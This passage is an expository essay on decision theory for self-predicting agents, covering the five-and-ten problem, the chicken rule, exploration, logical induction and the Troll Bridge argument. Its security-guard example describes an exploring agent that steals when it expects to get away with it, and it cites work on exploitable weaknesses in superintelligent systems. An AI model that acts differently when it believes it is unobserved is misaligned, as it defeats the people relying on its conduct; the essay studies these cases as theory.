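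Rabinowicz finds some uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices. An agent can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option that it thinks it is unlikely to take. Changes in these probabilities can also explain why some decisions are unstable. For example, if leaning towards one city is evidence that danger awaits there, then leaning that way makes the other city look better. And an agent that had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose needs a reason to discard that evidence today.

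The philosopher Jim Joyce also rejects the thesis. He argues that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling, so it may set aside the evidence about what it is likely to do. As an action comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that it will choose it, and this growing confidence is itself evidence that it will. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) similarly argues that, until shown wrong, we may infer directly from our reasons for doing something that we will do it. Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi differ mainly over words, since Ramsey and Levi would use "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief.

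The five-and-ten agent's belief that it will take the 5 is also self-fulfilling. Such beliefs are harmless in Joyce's model because the agent does not use an action's probability to calculate how good any action is. The five-and-ten agent goes wrong by breaking this rule, since its low estimate of the value of taking the 10 follows from its not taking the 10.

Alan Hájek attacks the thesis on other grounds in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). Liu and Price quote several of his objections in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). An agent's probabilities for its own actions would vanish when it began to deliberate and reappear when it stopped, though it had learned nothing. The gaps would also spread to anything the agent links to its choice. If I am choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and my wife will worry if and only if I go to Iraq, I can have no probability that she will worry.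 Onlookers could predict my choice and I couldn't, although I have more evidence than they do.

Liu and Price compare the missing probabilities to the missing route on a satnav that is recalculating. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learned something relevant at lunch, and is now thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and no other number is right yet. They admit that one could keep the old figure and mark it as out of date, and that whether to call it a "credence" is partly a matter of terminology. In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Vavova (2016) thinks Hájek is right about some of the arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis.

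For a programmer, the thesis is at most a design rule. Ramsey could say that his own action was not an intellectual problem for him, but a program that goes through all proofs up to some length treats "A() = 5" like any other sentence, and will find a proof of it if one exists within that length. The programmer would have to keep the result away from the part of the program that chooses. Rabinowicz mentions a similar version of the thesis, in which one module of the mind forms beliefs and another makes choices without access to the predictions. But hiding "A() = 5" is not enough, because "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" follows from it, and the choosing module could still act on that.

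### Predictions that defeat themselves

Perfect self-prediction can also be impossible for a reason that has nothing to do with betting. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious man called Bob who does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. The researchers decide to show Bob the machine's prediction. Three assumptions then conflict:

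- Prediction: some process f accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: some process g, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone can run g with f supplying the prediction.

If g receives f's prediction, either the prediction is wrong or g fails to rebel. Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts has the same structure. If Bob is his own predictor, Askell thinks one might reasonably deny Rebellion, since Bob may be unable to stop himself from foreseeing his action between forming the intention and acting. Otherwise she would give up Prediction, which doesn't trouble her much, because the prediction is one of the causes of the action it predicts.

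An agent can get into this position just by trying to choose the best option. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a safe option gives a reward of 1/2 for certain. A risky option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this same problem, and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent knows that it will choose the safe option, the risky one is worth 1 and it should switch. If it knows that it will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0 and it should switch back. So no deterministic agent can know every logical fact and also choose the best option here.

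Randomising removes the contradiction. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. The user gives it a program M and a number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if M does, and no if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer at random, with any odds.

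Let D be a program that queries whether D itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If D returned 1 with probability above 1/2, the answer would always be yes and D would always return 0.
- If D returned 0 with probability above 1/2, the answer would always be no and D would always return 1.
- So D returns each with probability exactly 1/2. Here the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin, and when it does, D does return each half the time.

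The oracle has complete knowledge of D, but this is knowledge of a probability. The same reasoning resolves the Simplified Adversarial Offer if the risky option's payoff depends on a separate run of the agent's program. The agent chooses each option half the time, and both are then worth 1/2.

A reflective oracle does not solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that the agent evaluates the 10 by asking the oracle whether a certain program returns 1. The program runs the world repeatedly until the agent takes the 10, then returns 1 if the payoff was above 5. If the agent never takes the 10, the program never stops, and the oracle may give any answer. If the oracle always answers no, the agent takes the 5 and nothing contradicts the oracle. The agent can therefore still make the self-fulfilling mistake, although an oracle that always answers yes, so that the agent takes the 10, is equally consistent.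 A reflective oracle is also impractical, because no ordinary computer can implement one for all programs.

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proves that uncertainty about oneself has its own limit, using an agent with two parts. Emma forms the agent's beliefs and Dan makes its decisions. Emma can't be certain what Dan will do, because even if she has just inspected him, he may change slightly before he acts. That uncertainty keeps her conditional expectations defined.

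Suppose Dan must pick one of n boxes. Emma is sure that a predictor knows her probabilities and has put the only prize in the first box that she thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of picking. There must be such a box, since her probabilities add up to 1. She can work out which box it is, but she must still think Dan has at least a 1 − 1/n chance of missing it, which is at least 90% with ten boxes. If Dan learned what she knew and she foresaw that he would act on it, her probabilities would change and the prize would be in a different box. Hoang concludes that a decision procedure may often choose what one's beliefs recommend, but that none can always do so.

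### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues give up logical omniscience, the assumption that a rational agent knows every relevant logical and mathematical truth. They ask what an agent should learn when it faces an endless series of decisions, but don't say how it should handle a single one.

In each round the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

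- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has grounds for every rejection. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. On those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

Suppose that in round t one option pays the binary digit of π at position 2^t, and another pays a known amount x. Computing the digit soon becomes infeasible. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and predicts a reward of exactly x. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and predict slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, the rewards are on average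 at least as high as these hypotheses predict, so the agent's estimates must approach at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn as much as it estimates. It therefore has to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known amount when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer causes no contradiction here. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always right, so the agent must average at least 1/2. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to avoid it. Oesterheld and colleagues define rewards only for the options the agent takes, so their theory doesn't have to specify what the risky option would have paid on the other rounds.

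The agent also does well in a repeated five-and-ten problem, with rewards scaled so that the 10 pays 1 and the 5 pays 1/2. An agent that kept taking the 5 would keep rejecting the hypothesis "take the 10 and expect 1". It would then have to test that hypothesis again and again, and every test would pay 1, as predicted. The agent would have no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, so it must come to take the 10 nearly always.

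I would not call this a theory of counterfactuals. Its success also depends on repetition, because an agent that meets the two bills only once can satisfy both conditions and still take the 5. Tests are also a form of exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes an action just to see what happens, and exploration has its own problems.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In most theories of learning agents, the agent sets its actions freely and predicts only the environment's responses. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead describe agents that predict their own next action along with their next observation. These agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent starts out uncertain about itself and learns what it is like by watching what it does.

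The agent's actions therefore become evidence about other things. If two agents came from the same base model, or arrived separately at similar strategies, then what one does is evidence of what the other will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as EDT-like reasoning. They also show that the link between agents can arise without being built in. If the agent begins by favouring universes with short descriptions, it will favour universes that contain similar agents, because one description can serve for both.

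The agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among those it considers. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents that are predicting the agent, so Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet it. They prove that their agents then approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs.

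A guarantee that the agent chooses well according to its own beliefs is weak in the case of the two bills, because the better the agent knows itself, the less its evidence bears on the actions it avoids. As it learns that it always takes the 5, the probability it assigns to taking the 10 shrinks towards zero. Its expectations about the 10 then depend on the few unlikely universes in which it takes the 10, and its experience gives it little reason to correct those expectations.

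### Suppositions that the agent has not yet refuted

Under a simpler proposal, the epistemic criterion, a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if it is consistent with what the agent knows. Someone who has not factorised 8,051 may suppose that it is prime and infer that 16,102 has exactly four divisors. Once she notices that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the supposition is no longer valid for her. Likewise, an agent may suppose any output of its own program until it has worked out the real one.

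The criterion should allow suppositions such as "8,051 is prime", so "consistent" must mean that she has not yet found a contradiction. If it meant that no contradiction follows, that supposition would never have been consistent with her knowledge of arithmetic. But if consistency depends on what she has found, then what follows from a supposition changes with each inference she draws, although nothing in the world has changed.

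The five-and-ten agent shows how serious this problem can be. At first it knows only the code of U, and the supposition A() = 10 leads to a payoff of 10. If it then proves the material conditional "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" before concluding that A() = 5, the supposition still passes the test but now leads to a payoff of 0 as well as 10. Once the agent derives A() = 5, it may no longer suppose A() = 10 at all. The criterion therefore gives three different results for the same option, and the agent's action depends on when it stops thinking.

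### Supposing that one has a different program

Jessica Taylor considers how a choice looks to the agent afterwards. A robot learns that its source code is A and takes action X. It then simulates A and finds that A returns X. But when it made the choice, it felt able to take Y. If it really could have taken Y, there should be a possible world in which A returns Y, but no such world is coherent. Taylor suggests two ways to avoid needing such a world.

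The first, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes, and no facts about what would have happened otherwise. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know its action, so it can look for true material conditionals of the form "if I take X, I get at least this much" and pick the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. Once it knows its action, the conditionals about the other actions are trivially true and no longer useful.

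Taylor saw two difficulties. A question that is open for one agent may be settled for another with more computing power, so they can disagree about whether an action was good, with nothing to settle which of them is right. The robot may also become certain of its action too early, which brings back spurious proofs. A critic of the proposal suggested replacing material conditionals with conditional probabilities that the agent treats as basic, as Ramsey did. This keeps the probabilities defined but doesn't specify what they should be.

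The second alternative, policy-dependent source code, holds the logic fixed and lets the code vary. If the robot had taken Y after seeing its code, it would have been a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked. The supposition is no longer impossible, but it changes the past, since the programmers must have written B and something must have led them to do so. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof that A returns 5 is not a problem for such an agent, because when it supposes taking the 10, it also supposes that it isn't running A.

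The critic worried mainly about which world the agent would imagine. Suppose the agent has chosen between left and right many times, and left has always yielded a reward of 10 and right a reward of 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine being a program that goes right despite all this experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be very different from the real one, and going right might yield 100 there. The agent would then go right for a reward that exists only in the imagined world.

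Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine a program built to maximise its reward going right when left is plainly better, so an agent that goes right should conclude that it isn't such a program. That may be the more natural world to imagine, but its payoffs are still a poor guide to what going right brings in the actual world, so the objection stands. Taylor has since come to think the idea works less well than it first seemed to.

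Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of FDT. A follower of FDT has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't return. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes a given action in the problem it faces. That could be true, since some possible agents do take the action. To suppose it, the agent only has to temporarily set aside the fact that it follows FDT.

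Schwarz only raises this as a question for FDT's defenders, and he thinks FDT's recommendations are wrong anyway. His supposition gives the right answer in the plain five-and-ten problem. "I am the kind of agent who takes the 10" does not contradict the world program's payoff rule, so the 10 is worth 10. A Prisoner's Dilemma with an identical program is harder. An agent that supposes it is the kind that cooperates can keep its belief that the other program is identical, in which case both cooperate, or its belief about the other program's actual code, in which case the other may defect. The supposition is possible either way, but it does not determine which belief the agent should keep.

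## Rules that keep an agent unsure of its action, and the Troll Bridge argument against them

A programmer can deliberately keep an agent unsure of its action. One way is to add a rule that the agent immediately takes any action it becomes certain it won't take. That certainty would then be mistaken, so an agent that reasons correctly never reaches it.

### The chicken rule

An agent with the chicken rule takes any action that its own formal system proves it won't take. This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov formulated the rule in April 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Slepnev based an agent on it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011).

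Slepnev's agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. If a program searches for a proof of some sentence and stops only when it finds one, the oracle's answer settles whether a proof exists. The agent therefore needs no limit on the length of its search, which in earlier designs was an arbitrary number in the code. Let S be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. The agent does the following:

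1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u for which S proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

In the five-and-ten problem, S can prove from U's code alone that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10. The agent would choose wrongly only if S also proved the spurious sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

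1. S would have proved that taking the 10 pays 10 and that taking the 10 pays 0.
2. U() has only one value, so S would also prove A() ≠ 10.
3. The agent would find that proof at the first step of its program, and take the 10.
4. S would then have proved a false sentence.

So if S is sound, it doesn't prove the spurious sentence. The agent finds the two sensible payoffs and takes the 10. Löb's theorem no longer applies either, because a proof of the spurious sentence would make Slepnev's agent take the 10, which would make the sentence false. The same proof made the original agent take the 5, which made the sentence true. Slepnev uses this argument to show that the agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and says it also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

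With this rule, S cannot prove what the agent will do. If S proved A() = 10, it would also prove A() ≠ 5, and the agent would take the 5. We can work out that the agent takes the 10 because we assume that S is sound, but S cannot prove its own soundness. The world is still deterministic and the agent still has its own code, but it can't deduce its action from that code. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, says that to avoid spurious proofs, an agent must be willing to defy a proof about its own action.

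The rule mentions only proofs about the action, but it also applies when a contradiction comes from a proof about something else. Suppose that an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and that S can prove from the picturing part of the agent's code that it will picture only the 5. An agent that takes the 10 pictures the 10, so supposing A() = 10 leads to a contradiction. S can therefore prove A() ≠ 10, and the rule applies. Only an agent with a limited search could miss that last proof.

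Some agents follow the rule even though it isn't written into them. One such agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action for which S proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If S proved that the agent doesn't take some action, S would also prove this conditional for that action and the highest payoff, because a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. The agent would then take the action, unless it had already found a proof of the same payoff for another one. *Musings on Exploration* describes this as an implicit exploration step.

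### From proofs to probabilities

An agent that follows evidential decision theory has a more direct use for such a rule, because it can't evaluate an action with probability 0. If its program makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0, it can't correctly assign probability 0 to any action. *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski's post on the problem of that name, puts this version in a series with three others. Here ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.01.

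| Rule | When the agent takes action a without comparing payoffs |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule for proofs | when it can prove that it won't take a |
| Chicken rule for probabilities | when P(a) = 0 |
| Epsilon-chicken | when P(a) is below ε |
| Epsilon-exploration | at random, with probability ε |

The two chicken rules at the top are equivalent if the agent assigns probability 0 to exactly the sentences it can disprove. Epsilon-chicken extends them to actions the agent almost never takes, because the agent has too little experience of those actions to predict their results well. Epsilon-exploration does much the same with randomness from outside the agent.

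Even without such a rule, an AI can't be quite certain of its action, because it can't know everything about the hardware that runs it. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty isn't enough. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious reasoning within that 95%. Second, an action caused by a hardware fault can have very different consequences from the same action taken normally. Suppose you almost always take the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged your circuits. Going right then looks terrible, because you would be insane and many other bad consequences would follow. It would be a mistake to always go left for that reason.

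Exploration corrects such mistakes by giving the agent experience. An agent that takes the 10 in one round out of a hundred sees that doing so yields 10. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If it knew that it wasn't about to explore, it could treat what it learned from exploring as irrelevant to ordinary rounds, and it would still have no evidence about taking the 10 in those rounds.

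### When exploring differs from choosing

Exploration can be harmful. With ε at 0.01, an agent that makes a million decisions will make about 10,000 of them at random, and one of those could be a disaster.

Exploration can also lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a randomly exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even when sure of getting away with it. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the theft may go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. But if the agent concluded that stealing pays and made it a policy, it would not get the job. Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably, and the results can be quite different when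 it takes the same action reliably and others respond to what they expect it to do.

### Logical induction

A learning agent also needs probabilities for mathematical sentences that it hasn't proved, including those about what its own program returns. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, gets them from an imaginary market. Each sentence has a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence proves true and nothing if it proves false, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell according to fixed strategies, while a theorem prover gradually settles more of the sentences. A logical inductor is a program that sets the prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

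For example, suppose that 70% of the sentences in an endless list about the results of long calculations are true, and that no quick program can find a pattern in which ones. If the prices stayed at 0.50, a trader that bought every share would gain 20 cents per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. The prices must therefore approach 0.70, even though the calculations that would settle the newest sentences are far from finished.

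An obvious way to build an agent on such a market is to have it look up the expected payoff of each action, given that it takes that action, and choose the highest. Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this agent can fail the five-and-ten problem forever. Suppose the agent faces the two bills repeatedly, and one trader starts with nearly all the money in the market. This trader bets that the 5 will pay 5 if the agent takes it, and that the 10 will pay nothing if the agent takes it. No other trader is rich enough to move the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The bet about the 5 was correct, and the bet about the 10 is void because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

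A reader suggested adding traders who always bet that each action has a probability of at least ε. The reply was that a positive price for "the agent takes the 10" does not hurt the wealthy trader, because its bets about the 10 lose money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the 10. According to another comment, a modified inductor that obeys propositional logic and assigns probability 1 to everything already proved would get this problem right, because the payoff of the 10 is so easy to prove. But people want inductive agents for problems where such proofs are unavailable.

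If the agent explores, the wealthy trader loses money whenever the agent takes the 10, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a fraction of about ε of rounds. Garrabrant then changes the payoffs to show what the agent can't learn by exploring. The agent still gets more for taking the 10, but it gets a much larger reward for being predicted to take the 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't predict when the agent will explore.

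Suppose that each bill pays its face value, and that the agent also receives 100 times the probability that the predictor assigns to its taking the 5. The agent takes its less usual bill in one round out of a hundred. Its payoffs are then:

| | In rounds when it takes the 5 | In rounds when it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that usually takes the 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Agent that usually takes the 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

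Whatever its habit, the agent observes that taking the 10 yields 5 more than taking the 5. It therefore learns to take the 10 and earns about 11 per round, when a steady habit of taking the 5 would have earned about 104. Its observations are accurate, but exploring doesn't change the prediction, so the agent never sees that the prediction depends on its habit. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy it. An exploratory defection surprises the opponent and yields a high payoff, so the agent starts to defect regularly, and the opponent learns to expect it.

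The difficulty also arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that in problems like Newcomb's, agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is best given that the agent follows that policy. In the table above, usually taking the 5 isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that habit would get more by taking the 10.

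If the problem is that nobody can predict the exploration, one could make it predictable, so that the agent learns how others respond to actions they foresee. *Predictable Exploration* describes two problems with this. If the logical inductor can also predict the exploration, the agent knows what it will do, and its expectations about its other actions may again be undefined or worthless. Even with good expectations, the agent doesn't seem to do the right thing in games against other agents.

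To reduce the losses from exploration, an agent could also explore ever more rarely, so that the share of rounds in which it explores shrinks towards zero but it never stops. *a difficulty with density zero exploration* finds a gap in the argument that it would never stop. That argument relies on a trader that would profit by betting against exploration if the agent had given it up. When the market learns only much later whether the agent explored, the trader may run up unlimited debts while it waits, and the argument fails.

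The other major obstacle in Garrabrant's post concerns secrets. Suppose the agent learns a random bit that a very powerful predictor doesn't know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided that the predictor expects it to take the 5 whenever the bit is 0. The agent would do best to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when the bit is 1. But once it knows that the bit is 0, it can't get the reward and the 10 is worth more, so it takes the 10 either way and never earns the reward. A poker player who bets the same way with good and bad cards accepts similar losses to keep the cards secret. A Bayesian agent could choose its policy using the probabilities it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor's early prices aren't a prior of that kind, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine this approach with logical induction.

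### A bridge that is safe for anyone with a good reason to cross

Sam Eisenstat found a different kind of problem, in the chicken rule itself. An agent wants to get across a river. It gets +10 if it crosses the bridge safely and 0 if it wades across instead. A troll lives under the bridge, and if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, the troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, which gives the agent −10. In the purely logical version, a dumb reason is unsound logic, so the troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a contradiction. Mathematicians almost universally believe that it doesn't, in which case the bridge is safe.

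The agent in this version searches for proofs about the highest payoffs first. Slightly condensed, the world and the agent are:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA proves a contradiction, return -10
    if A() = cross, return 10
    otherwise return 0

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10", cross
    if PA proves "if A() = wade then U() = 10", wade
    if PA proves "if A() = cross then U() = 0", cross
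    otherwise wade
```

Let Q be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves Q, and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. Together with Q, this gives crossing two different payoffs. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so PA also proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10".
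5. The first line of the agent's code makes it cross when PA proves that sentence. PA can check this, so it proves that the agent does cross.
6. By steps 3 and 5, PA proves a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
7. So if PA proves Q, then crossing really does lead to −10, which is what Q says. PA can follow steps 1 to 6 itself, so it proves □Q → Q.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.
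9. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing pays 10 or 0. The agent wades through the stream and gets 0.

Steps 4 and 5 use the implicit chicken rule, under which a proof that the agent won't cross makes it cross. A commenter pointed out that Demski had applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. Applying the theorem to the whole conditional Q, without that assumption, fixes the argument.

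Demski finds the agent's prediction crazy, because the agent is certain of an explosion when it should be unsure what would happen on the bridge. He doesn't blame it for wading. The agent acts only on proof, and proving that the bridge is safe for it would amount to proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

A commenter named Stuart objected that the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the code. If the last line made the agent cross by default, it could cross without PA being inconsistent, and step 2 would fail. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. He added that one can adapt the troll to the new agent by having it also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, since that isn't a good reason to cross either. Stuart then proposed a more general program that searches through all payoffs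 from the highest down, but agreed after some discussion that the proof works against that one too.

### The agent that will not risk a millionth

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need proof that the bridge is safe. If it thinks that PA is very probably consistent, one would expect it to cross. Demski tests this with an agent that assigns probability 1 to everything provable and uses the chicken rule for probabilities:

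```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0, cross
    if P(wade) = 0, wade
    otherwise take the action with the higher expected utility,
        or wade if they are equal
```

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. Q is the same sentence as before.

1. Suppose that Q is provable. The agent is then certain of Q, so the expected utility of crossing, if it is defined at all, is −10. Wading is worth 0.
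2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It can't have done so by comparing expected utilities, so P(cross) must have been 0.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true. The agent's logic can establish this, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent is now certain that crossing would bring −10, so it wades. The size of the loss hardly matters to the argument. If the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross, because step 1 needs only a payoff below 0. With those payoffs, an agent weighing the risk would cross if it thought the chance of getting over safely was better than about one in ten million.

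The chicken rule works as intended, keeping the agent's probability of crossing above 0 and so avoiding division by zero. But the agent crosses only when the rule forces it to, and the troll then blows up the bridge. The agent therefore judges crossing by what happens when it malfunctions, like the traveller who would go right only after a cosmic ray strike.

Several readers thought the argument would fail against a more realistic agent, which doesn't know every logical truth. Such an agent could cross on a rough estimate that the bridge is 99% likely to hold, without having seen any proof. Demski answered that the agent only has to accept the proofs it finds, and to find this one eventually. As in the five-and-ten problem, the argument then needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Demski agreed with a reader who raised this point, and added that the argument also needs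 some further assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof. A limited agent that never finds the proof can therefore go on crossing.

### An agent that crosses for years and then stops

Making the agent sometimes cross at random, so that it can see that the bridge holds, does not defeat the argument. In the version for exploring agents, the troll also blows up the bridge on exploratory crossings, since a coin toss is not a good reason to cross. The proof is then almost the same. If the agent has proved that crossing is bad, it won't choose to cross, so it can only be crossing because it is exploring or because its logic has failed, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases.

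Demski's post considers an exploring agent built on logical induction that meets the bridge repeatedly. He claims that it may collect +10 on every deliberate crossing for a long time and apparently learn that crossing is safe, then one day find the Troll Bridge proof and stop. He omits the proof of this claim, which is more complicated than the others. If he is right, a long record of success doesn't protect such an agent, because a proved sentence outweighs any amount of experience. Later experience won't correct it either, because it then crosses only when it explores, and on those occasions the bridge does blow up.

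Demski contrasts this with an ordinary reinforcement learner, which explores but does not use proofs. Such a learner may also avoid the bridge, because its exploratory crossings end badly. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses from the beginning, gets +10 and keeps crossing. A troll that punished every agent without a record of safe crossings would prevent any agent from building one, but then avoiding the bridge would be sensible. Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that reason logically, because they become certain that crossing leads to disaster, whatever they believed at the start.

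### Whether the agent has made a mistake

One commenter under *Troll Bridge* thought the reasoning looked sane when put in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so I am inconsistent, the bridge will blow up, and it's better not to cross. Demski accepted this as a fair paraphrase and said the reasoning was neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane.

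He tried to show what was wrong with it using chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, so she had better not try it. The commenter replied that this is a reasonable precaution if she has good evidence that she is playing badly today. Demski conceded that, but maintained that it's unreasonable if her only reason for thinking the sacrifice is dumb is that she would play badly afterwards, and her only reason for expecting to play badly is that she made a dumb move.

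The commenter has a good case about the agent that acts only on proof. That agent can never prove that crossing is safe, so it knows, independently of the circular proof, that crossing would be a sign of something wrong. But the agent that weighs probabilities could cross as a calculated risk, and its belief that it wouldn't cross for a good reason comes only from the circular proof.

Another objection is that the agent treats the consistency of arithmetic as something it can control. Whether PA is consistent doesn't depend on whether the agent crosses the bridge, yet the agent stays off as though crossing would make PA inconsistent. One reader thought the agent's conditional was right for an onlooker, who would have good reason to expect an explosion after seeing the agent step onto the bridge, but that the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause.

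Demski compares the Troll Bridge problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory (EDT). In the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. A simple EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, although quitting can't prevent cancer. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency in the agent's logic corresponds to the lesion. An agent that searches for proofs resembles an EDT agent because both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows.

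The usual defence of EDT doesn't work for Troll Bridge. Casper explains that a smoker can notice her urge to smoke, and once she knows about the urge, she learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. He adds that the defence fails when the correlation is perfect. The agent at the bridge faces such a correlation, because it has a proof that if it crosses, disaster follows.

Another reader defended the agent's apparent control over arithmetic. The reader argued that if PA proves from an agent's code that it won't take an action, and the agent takes it, then PA is inconsistent, so in a sense PA's consistency does depend on the agent. Demski didn't find this absurd in itself. He objected that the agent expects the bridge to collapse only because it expects the bridge to collapse, and that agents which think this way do badly. The complaint about control also applies less directly to the probabilistic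 version, where the troll responds to the agent's beliefs and not to the consistency of PA. But in every version, the agent rejects an action solely because of what taking it would reveal about the agent.

A reader proposed letting the agent avoid the proof, either by no longer thinking about a subject when further thought looks harmful or by returning to an earlier state of belief. Demski pointed out that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, and an agent's earliest estimates are usually its worst. It would also have no way to discover that it had wrongly judged a line of thought harmful. If the agent returned to an earlier state and forgot what it had learned, it would think the same thoughts again, and if it kept a note not to think them, it wouldn't really have returned. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for a solution that lets the agent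 cross while still believing everything it has proved.

One could also decide that Troll Bridge is too hard a problem to count against a theory. The troll is designed to defeat a particular kind of reasoning, and perhaps every kind of reasoning can be defeated by some problem designed for it. Demski considers this a possible conclusion, and he doesn't expect such situations to be common. When pressed for a case with real danger, he could offer only an alien superintelligence trolling a human-made AI. Casper's paper argues that even a superintelligent system could have stable weaknesses that rarely show except when an adversary exploits them, and refusing to cross safe bridges would be a good example. Such a weakness may be acceptable to someone who wants to know whether a machine will work. But the theory is less satisfying as an account of what would happen if the agent crossed, because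 it gives a definite but wrong answer.

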